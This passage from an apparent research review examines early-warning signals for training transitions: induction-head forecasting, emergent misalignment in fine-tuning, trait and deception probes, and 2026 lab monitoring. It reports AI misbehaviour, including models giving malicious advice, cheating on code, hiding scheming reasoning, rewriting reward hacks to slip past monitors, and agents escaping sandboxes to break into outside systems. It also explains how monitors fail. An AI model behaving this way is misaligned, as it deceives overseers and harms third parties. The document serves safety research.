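Researchers chose most of the signals described so far by looking back over finished runs. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way, and that nobody has yet used the learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. The prospective work they describe mostly relies on model outputs. One group used smaller models and partly trained checkpoints to try to forecast which passages a model would memorise. Another fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

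*Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) predicts during training when a small image network's performance on unfamiliar images will drop, using the network's current state and recent history. The network learns to classify handwritten digits from images that contain a shortcut, a feature that always matches the right answer. Predictions based only on how long training had lasted were less accurate. But for a different type of network, the researchers could not estimate how often the signal would go off in runs where performance never dropped, and they left the design of an actual alarm to future work.

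Howe's preprint, which supplied the earlier definitions of lead time and false alarm, does score an alarm this way. It has one author, and there seems to be no peer-reviewed version or independent replication. It forecasts only one ability, induction, in small language models, and researchers already knew the precursor of that ability. All the experiments ran on one consumer graphics card, though, so another group could repeat them cheaply.

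Howe committed each forecasting rule, and the results that would count as failure, to a public code repository before starting the runs that would test the rule. This is much better than choosing a rule afterwards. But no outside body held the registration, so readers have to trust that Howe didn't try the tests privately first.

### Thirty runs that differed only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The precursor was the previous-token head in the first layer. The induction head needs it to find a match, so there was good reason to expect the previous-token head to form first.

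The previous-token head gave early warning of the ability, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15 per cent of training, compared with 50 steps for the best loss rule. Seeds where the head formed early were almost always those where the ability arrived early. Across the 30 runs, the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977.

Rank correlation can be high even when the seeds differ little. Howe set a minimum in advance for how much the seeds had to differ, and they exceeded it by only 0.01. If most runs acquire the ability at nearly the same time, a developer could do almost as well with a forecast made before training starts.

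Such a forecast exists. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with many different batch sizes and context lengths, and found that induction heads form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

steps, where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. The size of the model made no significant difference. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. Some of this closeness comes from the enormous range of batch sizes, since bigger batches mean more tokens at any given step. Still, three seeds at each of six settings gave similar times. This study has also been through peer review, and Aoyama (2026) published it in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine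 Learning.

The formula gives every seed the same forecast, so it couldn't have ranked Howe's 30 runs. A forecast based on the individual run would be much more useful for abilities whose timing varies from seed to seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds such abilities in the Pythia models, where they appear abruptly when the model learns the attention patterns that the task needs.

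### What the blind tests found

Howe's first rule added a fixed delay to the time of the alarm. It also gave an interval around the forecast, with a width based on the rule's errors on earlier runs. Howe tested this rule on held-out seeds and then, blind, on two new configurations. A later rule, which made the delay proportional to the alarm time, had one blind test at a new learning rate.

| Test | Rule | Events inside the interval | Lowest true success rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
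|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings (not blind) | Fixed delay | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| First new configuration (blind) | Fixed delay | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Second new configuration (blind) | Fixed delay | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate (blind) | Proportional delay | 5 of 5 | 55% |

The last column shows how little a few runs can establish. A rule whose intervals were right only 55 per cent of the time would still get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. The rule Howe finally recommends is the one tested on only five blind runs.

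The fixed delay passed two blind tests but turned out to be wrong, so Howe replaced it. Halving the learning rate made the gap between the precursor and the ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would grow to more than 2,200, so the fixed rule would have forecast the ability over 1,200 steps too early. The rule had passed the blind tests because the two new configurations happened not to change the overall pace of learning.

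Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm typically came at 0.843 of the time to the ability, with a range from 0.739 to 0.898. Dividing by 0.843 gives the proportional rule:

time of the ability ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm.

The forecast interval runs from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, which is roughly what the extremes of those 80 runs imply. For an alarm at step 5,000, the rule predicts the ability at step 5,950, with an interval from step 5,550 to step 6,800. The developer would have between 550 and 1,800 steps of notice. In the five blind runs, the ability appeared at between 1.16 and 1.23 times the alarm time.

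Unlike the law Xu fitted to grokking, this one can produce a forecast, because the alarm comes later when the ability does. Howe can't yet explain the fraction and doesn't know whether it would hold for other abilities or architectures.

Howe and Aoyama's group also appear to disagree about batch size. According to the formula, halving the batch delays induction heads by a factor of 2^0.37, or about 1.3. If the gap is a nearly fixed fraction of the total time, Howe's result suggests a delay closer to a factor of two. The difference may arise because Howe used artificial languages, while the formula comes from natural text. Still, the disagreement is a reason to check either rule before applying it to a new setting.

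### The order in public models

Howe also examined public checkpoints from three families of language models (Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2). In all three, the previous-token head formed before the model could do induction. This was clearest in OLMo-2, which had the head after 1 billion training tokens but couldn't yet do induction. However, both parts of Howe's registered prediction for Pythia failed. The head formed earlier, and the loss curve was a better signal, than predicted.

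It is hard to learn much more from these models because their checkpoints are so far apart. Pythia's batches had 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula predicts that induction heads form at about step 390. The nearest public checkpoints are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000. If the previous-token head formed 84 per cent of the way to step 390, at about step 330, both kinds of head would form between the same two checkpoints. Pythia's checkpoints can therefore show the order in which they form only if the gap is longer than in Howe's small models, or if a checkpoint happens to fall inside it. The original OLMo models may be even less informative because, as Aoyama and colleagues point out, their first checkpoint after the start comes at about 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads have formed.

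In a real training run such as Pythia's, the same calculation would give a warning of about 60 steps out of 143,000. The warning would be so short because Howe's 15 per cent is a share of the time the ability takes to appear, and induction appears very early.

### Runs in which the ability could not form

To measure false alarms, Howe needed runs in which the model never learned induction. Ordinary training rarely produces such runs, so Howe created them by either removing whatever in the data rewarded induction or changing the architecture to block the circuit.

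Aoyama and colleagues ran experiments that suggest how to do this with more realistic text. They generated text from English word-pair statistics while controlling how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. Induction heads didn't form when 10 per cent of tokens were recurrences but only 10 or 20 per cent of those were followed by the same token as before.

In Howe's original language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only as part of the induction circuit. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which the next token depended on the last two. This took several attempts, because the previous-token head never formed when a language was too hard to learn, and induction didn't form before training ended when a language was too rich.

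Howe blocked induction in ten runs on the finished trap language. The previous-token head still formed in all ten because it helped with the task directly, and the precursor rule raised a false alarm every time. Howe had predicted this failure.

Real text resembles the trap language more than the original one. In English, "Times" is more likely to follow "York" if the word before "York" was "New". Previous-token heads therefore help a model predict English whether or not it ever learns induction, which may be why they formed earlier in Pythia than Howe expected.

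To repair the rule, Howe combined the internal signal with a behavioural one. The new alarm goes off only when the previous-token head has formed and a graded test of the ability shows some progress at the same evaluation. This rule raised no false alarms in either language, and its alarms came in the same order as the events. Howe reports that the behavioural signal alone also raises false alarms in some conditions, so the internal measurement still helps.

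But a combined alarm can't go off before the behaviour has begun to change, and it requires a test that can detect partial progress. Such a test is easy to make for induction. Aoyama and colleagues found that the average rank a model gave to the correct continuation improved at about the same time as the attention pattern of its induction heads, while accuracy rose slightly later. No comparable graded test exists for a disposition to deceive, so developers couldn't use a combined alarm where they most need one.

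More runs on the original language wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the false alarms came from the kind of data rather than chance. Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. Ecologists, climate scientists and others use a standard set of statistical signs to anticipate abrupt changes. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show these signs but never change abruptly afterward.

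### The grokking benchmark

Howe's other benchmark covers 466 grokking runs and gave much worse results. It also contains trap runs, in which the model develops a convincing internal structure but doesn't generalise. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) describes one way to produce this effect, which is to add a training term that pushes the model to group its inputs by something irrelevant to the task, such as whether a number is large or small. The model can learn these groups, but only 1 of 15 such runs went on to grok. In the benchmark, trap runs produced stronger signals than runs that grokked, so no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent.

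After the training recipe changed, monitors that had raised no alarms in the event-free runs stopped detecting grokking. This is probably because a strict threshold sits just below the signal's usual peak, so a modest drop in the signal's scale can keep it from reaching the threshold. Howe concludes that a fitted threshold is valid only for the conditions in which it was fitted, and that developers should retest a monitor after any substantial change to training.

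The label-free signal, which had seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, failed for a different reason. It had been responding to an intervention Howe made in those runs, not to grokking. Without the confirmation runs, it would have looked like one of the best early warnings reported.

### How much a clean record proves

Howe reports no false alarms from the correctly combined rule in 33 blocked language-model runs. If a rule's true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in 33 independent runs is

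(1 − r)^33,

which is 5 per cent when r is about 8.7 per cent. So at 95 per cent confidence, the clean record still allows a false-alarm rate of nearly 9 per cent.

The total of 33 also mixes two languages. The hardest test of the combined rule is the trap language, where Howe blocked the ability in ten runs. Zero false alarms in ten runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 26 per cent. Howe says the combined rule came from the trap experiment, so new trap runs would test it better than the original ones. The precursor rule is free of false alarms only if the trap runs are excluded.

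False-alarm rates from different studies are comparable only if they measure the same thing. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a rate of 2.0 per cent for a monitor of harmful behaviour acquired in fine-tuning, but this is a share of checkpoints, whereas Howe's rate is a share of runs. All five of the monitor's false positives came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold, so they would count as early alarms under Howe's definitions. A low rate per checkpoint can also hide a high rate per run. If a monitor had a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm at each of 100 independent checkpoints, it would go off at least once in 87 per cent of harmless runs.

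Howe doesn't claim that the method is ready for the largest models. Most of the abilities that developers worry about have no known precursor, and developers usually train a model of that size only once, without dozens of seeds or blocked versions for comparison. Howe suggests that a library of blocked runs would be the most useful thing for developers to take from this work. They could build one with smaller models, but they would have to show that the false-alarm rate carries over to the large run, which it failed to do in grokking.

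### Most transitions are harmless

Even a low false-alarm rate becomes a problem when dangerous transitions are rare. Suppose a training run has 1,000 transitions and one of them is dangerous. A monitor detects dangerous transitions 90 per cent of the time and wrongly raises an alarm at 1 per cent of benign ones. It will raise about 10 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

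0.9 / (0.9 + 9.99) = 0.083,

or about 8 per cent.

If the false-alarm rate were 8.7 per cent, the highest rate consistent with Howe's 33 runs, there would be about 87 false alarms, and only 1 per cent of all alarms would be real. This is only a rough illustration, because Howe's rate is per run and the rate here is per transition. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09 per cent. To establish a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need to test the monitor on about 3,300 benign transitions without a false alarm.

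Nobody knows what proportion of transitions are dangerous, but benign ones are common even in simple networks. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) counts how often an image classifier abruptly reorganises its internal representation of the classes. On two standard image datasets, networks that went through more of these transitions ended up less accurate, with correlations of −0.83 or stronger. The count could help a developer judge the quality of a training run, but not whether the network has learned something dangerous.

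An early signal can even come before an improvement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) switched an image model to very small batches partway through training. After 25 batches, an internal measure already differed clearly from its value in an undisturbed run, while the difference in loss was still within ordinary noise. The early difference predicted better accuracy later. The comparison used one seed per condition and a threshold chosen afterwards, so the lead time is unreliable. But a developer who had treated the signal as an alarm might have stopped a run that was about to improve.

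### Ranking the alarms

A developer who can't investigate every alarm may do better to prioritize them by how unfamiliar the change is than by its size, which, as discussed earlier, is a poor guide to danger. Induction heads, for example, form in nearly every language model, and the formula roughly predicts when. A developer who gets an alarm around that step could check for them directly and, if they have formed, move on. Smaller models trained on the same data could show what other changes to expect.

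If a developer could recognise 90 per cent of benign transitions this way, the ten false alarms in the example would fall to one, and nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. However, a dangerous change might coincide with a familiar one, and the developer could dismiss both. The list would also be least complete for abilities that appear only in large models, including many of the ones people worry about most.

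A follow-up test could achieve a similar reduction. Suppose it confirms 90 per cent of the dangerous transitions that the monitor caught and clears 90 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves about 0.8 real alarms and one false one, assuming the two tests' errors are independent. In the trap language, measuring the previous-token head a second time would have repeated the same error in all ten runs. The combined rule worked because its second part measured something different.

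How many false alarms a developer can accept depends on what they do when an alarm sounds. Barez and colleagues describe researchers who forecast memorisation and gave priority to catching every case, because a miss meant training a full model that would leak the memorised passage, while a false alarm wasted only a small trial run. In a large training run, saving an extra checkpoint and running a few more tests also takes few resources, so it might be reasonable even if only one alarm in twelve is real. Pausing the run is far more disruptive, and after ten needless pauses a developer would probably start ignoring the monitor's alarms.

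## Misalignment acquired in fine-tuning: internal signals against behavioural tests and probes

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing researchers have to a dangerous disposition that forms while they watch. In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model and trains it further on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, got the same effect with bad advice. One of their models, fine-tuned on incorrect advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. (This is not one of the Wang groups in earlier sections.)

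Misalignment acquired in fine-tuning is an easier case than deception because the model does not hide the change. Researchers usually measure it by asking the model open-ended questions and having another language model score each response from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. In the most common version, the misalignment rate is the share of responses that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

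The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing interesting answers to them. The rate was 20 per cent on those questions and 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate also depends on the choice of judge and thresholds, and that two models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. Researchers measure the lead time of each internal signal against this rate, so an error in the rate changes all the lead times.

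### How reliably it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared with both random seeds in only 2 of 12 open models, both of which had more than 200 billion parameters. They compared each model with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, so that they didn't count general damage from fine-tuning as misalignment. In smaller models, bad advice seems to cause misalignment more effectively than insecure code does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 27 to 35 per cent after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

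The mixed results are useful for testing alarms because they include runs in which misalignment never developed. Resistant models and harmless datasets provide these runs naturally, whereas Howe had to block induction artificially to get runs in which it never formed.

### A transition that was hard to reproduce

Most of these studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The adapted version of a weight matrix W is

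W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. When r is 1, B is a single column, so everything the adapter adds to the layer's output lies along one line.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used such adapters to build "model organisms", small models with a deliberate fault for researchers to study. They reported a sharp transition in which the learned direction rotated and the gradient norm (the size of the training signal) spiked, and they linked this to the rise in misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement. If v(t) is the adapter's vector at step t, the rotation at that step is the cosine of the angle between

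v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t).

If v moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (2, 0), the cosine is −1. If it turns at (1, 0) and ends at (1, 1) instead, the cosine is 0, and if it goes back to (0, 0), the cosine is 1.

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a rotation near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the misalignment scores and didn't recur in the later phases. The direction kept oscillating whether the model was getting better or worse.

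This gives reason to doubt the transition but does not clearly refute it. Rao and colleagues compared the rotation of a rank-one adapter with misalignment scores from a separate rank-32 run, and they tested behaviour much less often than they measured rotation. Even if the original result holds, it offers little warning. The formula uses the vector from five steps later, so if the rotation coincides with the change in behaviour, a developer would see it five steps after that change.

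Rao and colleagues also found that a feature of the data as superficial as answer length can easily mislead. About 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to cure the model so thoroughly that risky advice no longer affected it, largely because the safe answers were longer. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

### The task comes first, then the misalignment

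Schreiber and Goldstein tracked models' behaviour over 40 steps of fine-tuning on insecure code. They looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. In the seven runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned between 75 and 100 per cent of the coding task, 93 per cent on average.

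A developer could therefore have avoided most of the misalignment without looking inside the model, by stopping training when the task was nearly learned. But finding the right checkpoint required a behavioural test, and a difference can fail to reach significance because the test is too small. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite Arnold and Lörch, who found that alignment degrades last, after changes in style and persona have peaked. The earliest sign may therefore be a change in the model's writing style, but harmless fine-tuning also changes style.

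A falling training loss can warn of misalignment only when the developer already knows the data is bad, because the loss also falls when a model learns correct mathematics. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the narrow dataset fell, and that this relationship held when the learning-rate schedule changed.

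### A feature that rose while the score was zero

In the OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues looked for the internal cause by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become after fine-tuning, then tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. The most effective feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the behaviour.

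They then fine-tuned separate models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad.

The feature rose while the behavioural score was zero, but this was across models trained on different data, not across checkpoints of one run, so the experiment gives no estimate of lead time. The 5 per cent models may have been misaligned too rarely for a test with 44 prompts to detect. Or they may have learned only to give occasional bad advice, in which case an alarm would be false by the earlier definition. Sampling many more responses from those models would help distinguish these possibilities.

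A second result is more persuasive because the feature picked up a problem that the main misalignment test missed. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but scored zero on that test. Better-chosen behavioural tests also found the problem, showing that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues reduced the need to know the danger in advance. They ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without any questions designed to reveal misalignment, and the features for the toxic persona and three sarcastic personas were still among the top 100. A person could read 100 feature descriptions in an afternoon. But the steering step still used the misalignment test, and the comparison covered a brief fine-tuning run with one prominent effect. Longer and more varied training would change many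 more features at once.

Watching only the features already on the list could also miss misalignment that develops through other features. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained the features known to drive misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back with longer training. Evidently, a model can become misaligned without relying on the known features, at least when training constrains them.

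### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that starts from a named trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to suppress it. A judge discards responses that are incoherent or fail to follow the prompt. The persona vector is

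v = average activation when showing the trait − average activation when suppressing it.

To monitor a trait, a developer measures how far the model's activations have moved along the trait's vector v. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), these vectors predict the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. Researchers also use them to filter training data and steer models away from a trait.

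Predicting the outcome before training is harder than filtering. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on questions before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmfulness. But they fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer couldn't have made these predictions before fine-tuning.

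Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced the vectors back through the pretraining of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion parameters. They could extract an "evil" vector after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and it still steered the finished assistant. This is a problem for the 2023 proposal because a model trained on human writing can represent malicious characters almost from the start, so the presence of that structure doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. If fine-tuning mainly makes the model use a character it can already represent, there may be no new structure forming for a developer to detect.

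### A direct comparison of monitors

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* provides the best head-to-head test so far. The study used the original model to compute a direction for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, it ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted on earlier runs with known misalignment rates, predicted the misalignment rate from these seven measurements. A prediction above 6 per cent triggered the alarm.

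They tested this monitor and several alternatives on 468 checkpoints of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The measured misalignment rate exceeded 6 per cent at 217 of the checkpoints.

| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| "Evil" persona vector alone | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change, found without naming traits | 18.0% | 2.0% |
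| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The named traits were clearly the best at detecting misalignment, but they rarely detected it early. In the 24 runs that crossed the threshold, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4, so the median lead was zero. This is unsurprising because the researchers fitted the monitor to predict the current misalignment rate. A monitor fitted to the rate several checkpoints later might give some warning, if the activations contain that information.

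The monitor is therefore useful mainly as a substitute for the behavioural test that requires less computation. It takes one pass over the prompts at each checkpoint, whereas the behavioural test requires the model to write responses and a judge to score every one. But the monitor must first be calibrated, which took 48 fine-tuning runs with behavioural scores at 624 checkpoints.

The calibration also has to include examples of the danger. When the researchers left out all the harmful-advice datasets, the monitor missed 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the sports dataset, the only remaining one that made every model misaligned, the monitor missed 68 per cent.

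Harmless training also shifts the activations. During a longer run on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the main direction of change went off at about 69 per cent of checkpoints, though the model never became misaligned. Adding the training step and the rate of change to the alarm removed nearly all these false alarms.

### How monitors go out of date

A direction computed at one checkpoint may not suit a later one. In OLMo-3, the earliest persona vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. A probe using the early direction would register only about 0.3 units when activations move one unit along the final direction, and it would also respond to movement unrelated to the trait. The early vectors can steer the finished model, but that doesn't mean they measure the trait accurately. Neighbouring checkpoints had similar vectors, so a developer could keep the probe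 current by recomputing it regularly, which would require collecting new responses each time.

Fine-tuning runs are much shorter, and there the seven trait directions remained useful. The alarm's calibration was what failed:

- When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. The activations had shifted fully within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA.
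- When they applied a monitor calibrated on the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Recalibrating on that model's own runs reduced the misses to 16 per cent.
- When fine-tuning began from a model that was already misaligned, the alarm never went off, probably because the monitor measures change from the starting point. Recalibration didn't restore comparable accuracy.

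The last failure is the most worrying for a developer who trains a model in several stages, because a problem introduced in an early stage becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### Probes for deception

An openly malicious model is easy to catch by reading its answers, so the case for internal monitoring is stronger for models that lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false. They then tested the probes on agents secretly pursuing a second task.

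On one set of tasks, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, and the best language model that read only the agent's actions reached 97.7 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. The two perform similarly, but the probe takes far less computation.

In another test, a probe distinguished lies from honest denials that nothing in the visible text could have separated. Two models denied having the same hidden goal in transcripts with the same structure, but only one of them was lying. The probe detected 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials.

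Hollinsworth and colleagues show that a model's activations can reveal a lie that its outputs conceal, but they tested finished models, not successive training checkpoints. Most of their training data is also artificial, and they note that an earlier group found probes ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting. A lie detector might also miss emergent misalignment, because a model that openly recommends robbing a bank isn't lying.

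### Four instruments for one job

The table compares the main options for a developer who wants to know whether a fine-tuning run is producing a dangerous disposition.

| Instrument | Work at each checkpoint | Knowledge of the danger | Rare behaviour | Model that recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Write and judge hundreds of responses | Needed to choose questions and scoring rules | Needs thousands of responses | Can be fooled |
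| Probe for a named trait | One pass over about 100 prompts | Needed, usually with labelled examples | Unknown; depends on the prompts | Promising on finished models; untested during training |
| Unsupervised feature comparison | One pass, then a person reads the top features | Not needed to rank features | May show a change before the behaviour is common | Untested |
| LLC or susceptibilities | Hundreds of sampling steps | Not needed to detect a change, but needed to interpret it | Averaged away unless the data trigger it | Untested |

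Rao and colleagues judged 400 responses at each checkpoint they tested. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 1,000, a sample of that size has a 33 per cent chance of containing any misbehaviour. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 responses.

Developers can make behavioural tests more sensitive without looking inside the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compares the probability a model gives to a fixed misaligned response with the probability it gives to an aligned one. After fine-tuning, the misaligned response had become more likely relative to the aligned one in at least 49 of 50 pairs. The comparison doesn't require generating new responses, and it can detect a shift long before the model would choose the misaligned response. The paper applies it to finished models and takes the misaligned responses from one of them, but a developer who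 already had a set of such pairs could run it at every checkpoint. An internal signal should count as an earlier warning only if it appears before this test detects a shift, as well as before the misalignment rate rises.

A deceptive model that recognises tests could pass either kind of behavioural test. This is partly why the trait monitor reads activations on neutral prompts. But a model that recognises those prompts as a test might also represent them differently. The monitor's designers left this possibility and deliberately hidden backdoors for future work.

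None of these comparisons includes the LLC or susceptibilities, and apparently no published study follows either through the onset of emergent misalignment. The computation required may be part of the reason. Ji and colleagues' first whole-model estimates for Pythia-1B took 420 sampling steps per checkpoint, while the fine-tuning runs in the trait-monitor comparison lasted only about 120 training steps. A rank-one adapter has far fewer parameters than the whole model, so sampling only the adapter's parameters would be a more practical place to start.

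## Frontier training runs in 2026: what developers watch and what they could do on a warning

By August 2026, OpenAI was reading its models' activations during much of their training. It was looking for misbehavior, which is closer to a deception probe's purpose than to the 2023 proposal's aim of finding structure as it forms.

### What developers monitored

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often with tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and graders score its attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors RL runs that involve tools. Activation classifiers, which inspect the model's internal activity much as a probe does, run on every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions,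 its written reasoning and the full record of the attempt. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November, OpenAI could also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A susceptibility analysis that takes five days would be too slow for this process, but it might still be useful for a danger that develops over weeks.

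OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the monitored models. So at least one developer will use a lot of compute for monitoring when the alerts are specific enough to act on.

But an activation classifier detects only the kinds of activity its designers chose, and only once the model engages in them. A developer could use it to track development by running successive checkpoints on the same recorded transcripts and plotting the average score. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published such a curve.

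Developers also test checkpoints from the middle of training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collects several results from these tests. During RL training of OpenAI's o3 model, the rate at which its written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. The paper also cites a warning from the evaluation group Apollo Research that signs of scheming can increase during training and then stop being visible, because the model stops writing out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. If so, there is a period when the model is misaligned but can't yet hide it, as the argument for early warning requires. Developers could catch the problem in that period by reading transcripts, without measuring anything inside the model.

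Some measurements that developers can record during training may predict future reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task. Barez and colleagues describe a predictor that uses the reward model's uncertainty, how far the trained model has drifted from its starting point, and how varied its outputs are. It had an AUROC of 0.82.

Anthropic monitors RL transcripts too. Charnock and colleagues report that the company tested its monitoring on known reward hacks and reliably caught about 90 per cent of them. When a model could repeatedly rewrite the detected hacks after seeing the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of the tested hacks fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic also screens its training environments before using them, but has acknowledged that it didn't catch every problematic one in time.

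Monitoring can also fail because nobody switched it on. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandbox (a restricted environment for running code) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on those evaluations, so a better signal wouldn't have helped.

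Written reasoning helps monitors catch bad behaviour, but it may become less useful. In tests by METR, another evaluation group, monitors caught 52 per cent of bad behaviour on average without access to the model's reasoning and 80 per cent with it. OpenAI's Astra is much better than its predecessor at completing tasks without written reasoning, and at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company evaluates during training how easily others can monitor a model. By December OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This growing difficulty is probably the best practical reason to develop internal signals.

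At that time, OpenAI proposed setting industry-wide capability limits using perplexity along with other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 nats corresponds to a perplexity of 2. Such a limit could indicate how capable a model has become, but, like the loss curve, it would not show the model's dispositions, which can differ greatly between two models with equal perplexity.

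### What triggered the pauses

OpenAI stopped or held back work on its models at least four times in 2026. The published triggers were the models' behavior and evidence of one model's capabilities.

In July, OpenAI paused access to a model designed for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that limited internal use had revealed failures that the existing evaluations missed. The company built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access.

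In August, OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, citing the attack on Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. OpenAI introduced the expanded activation monitoring as part of its response, so the classifiers didn't prompt the pause. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer while researchers tested the safeguards in smaller runs.

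In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The activation classifiers may have helped staff notice the original escape, but the report mentions only the configuration error.

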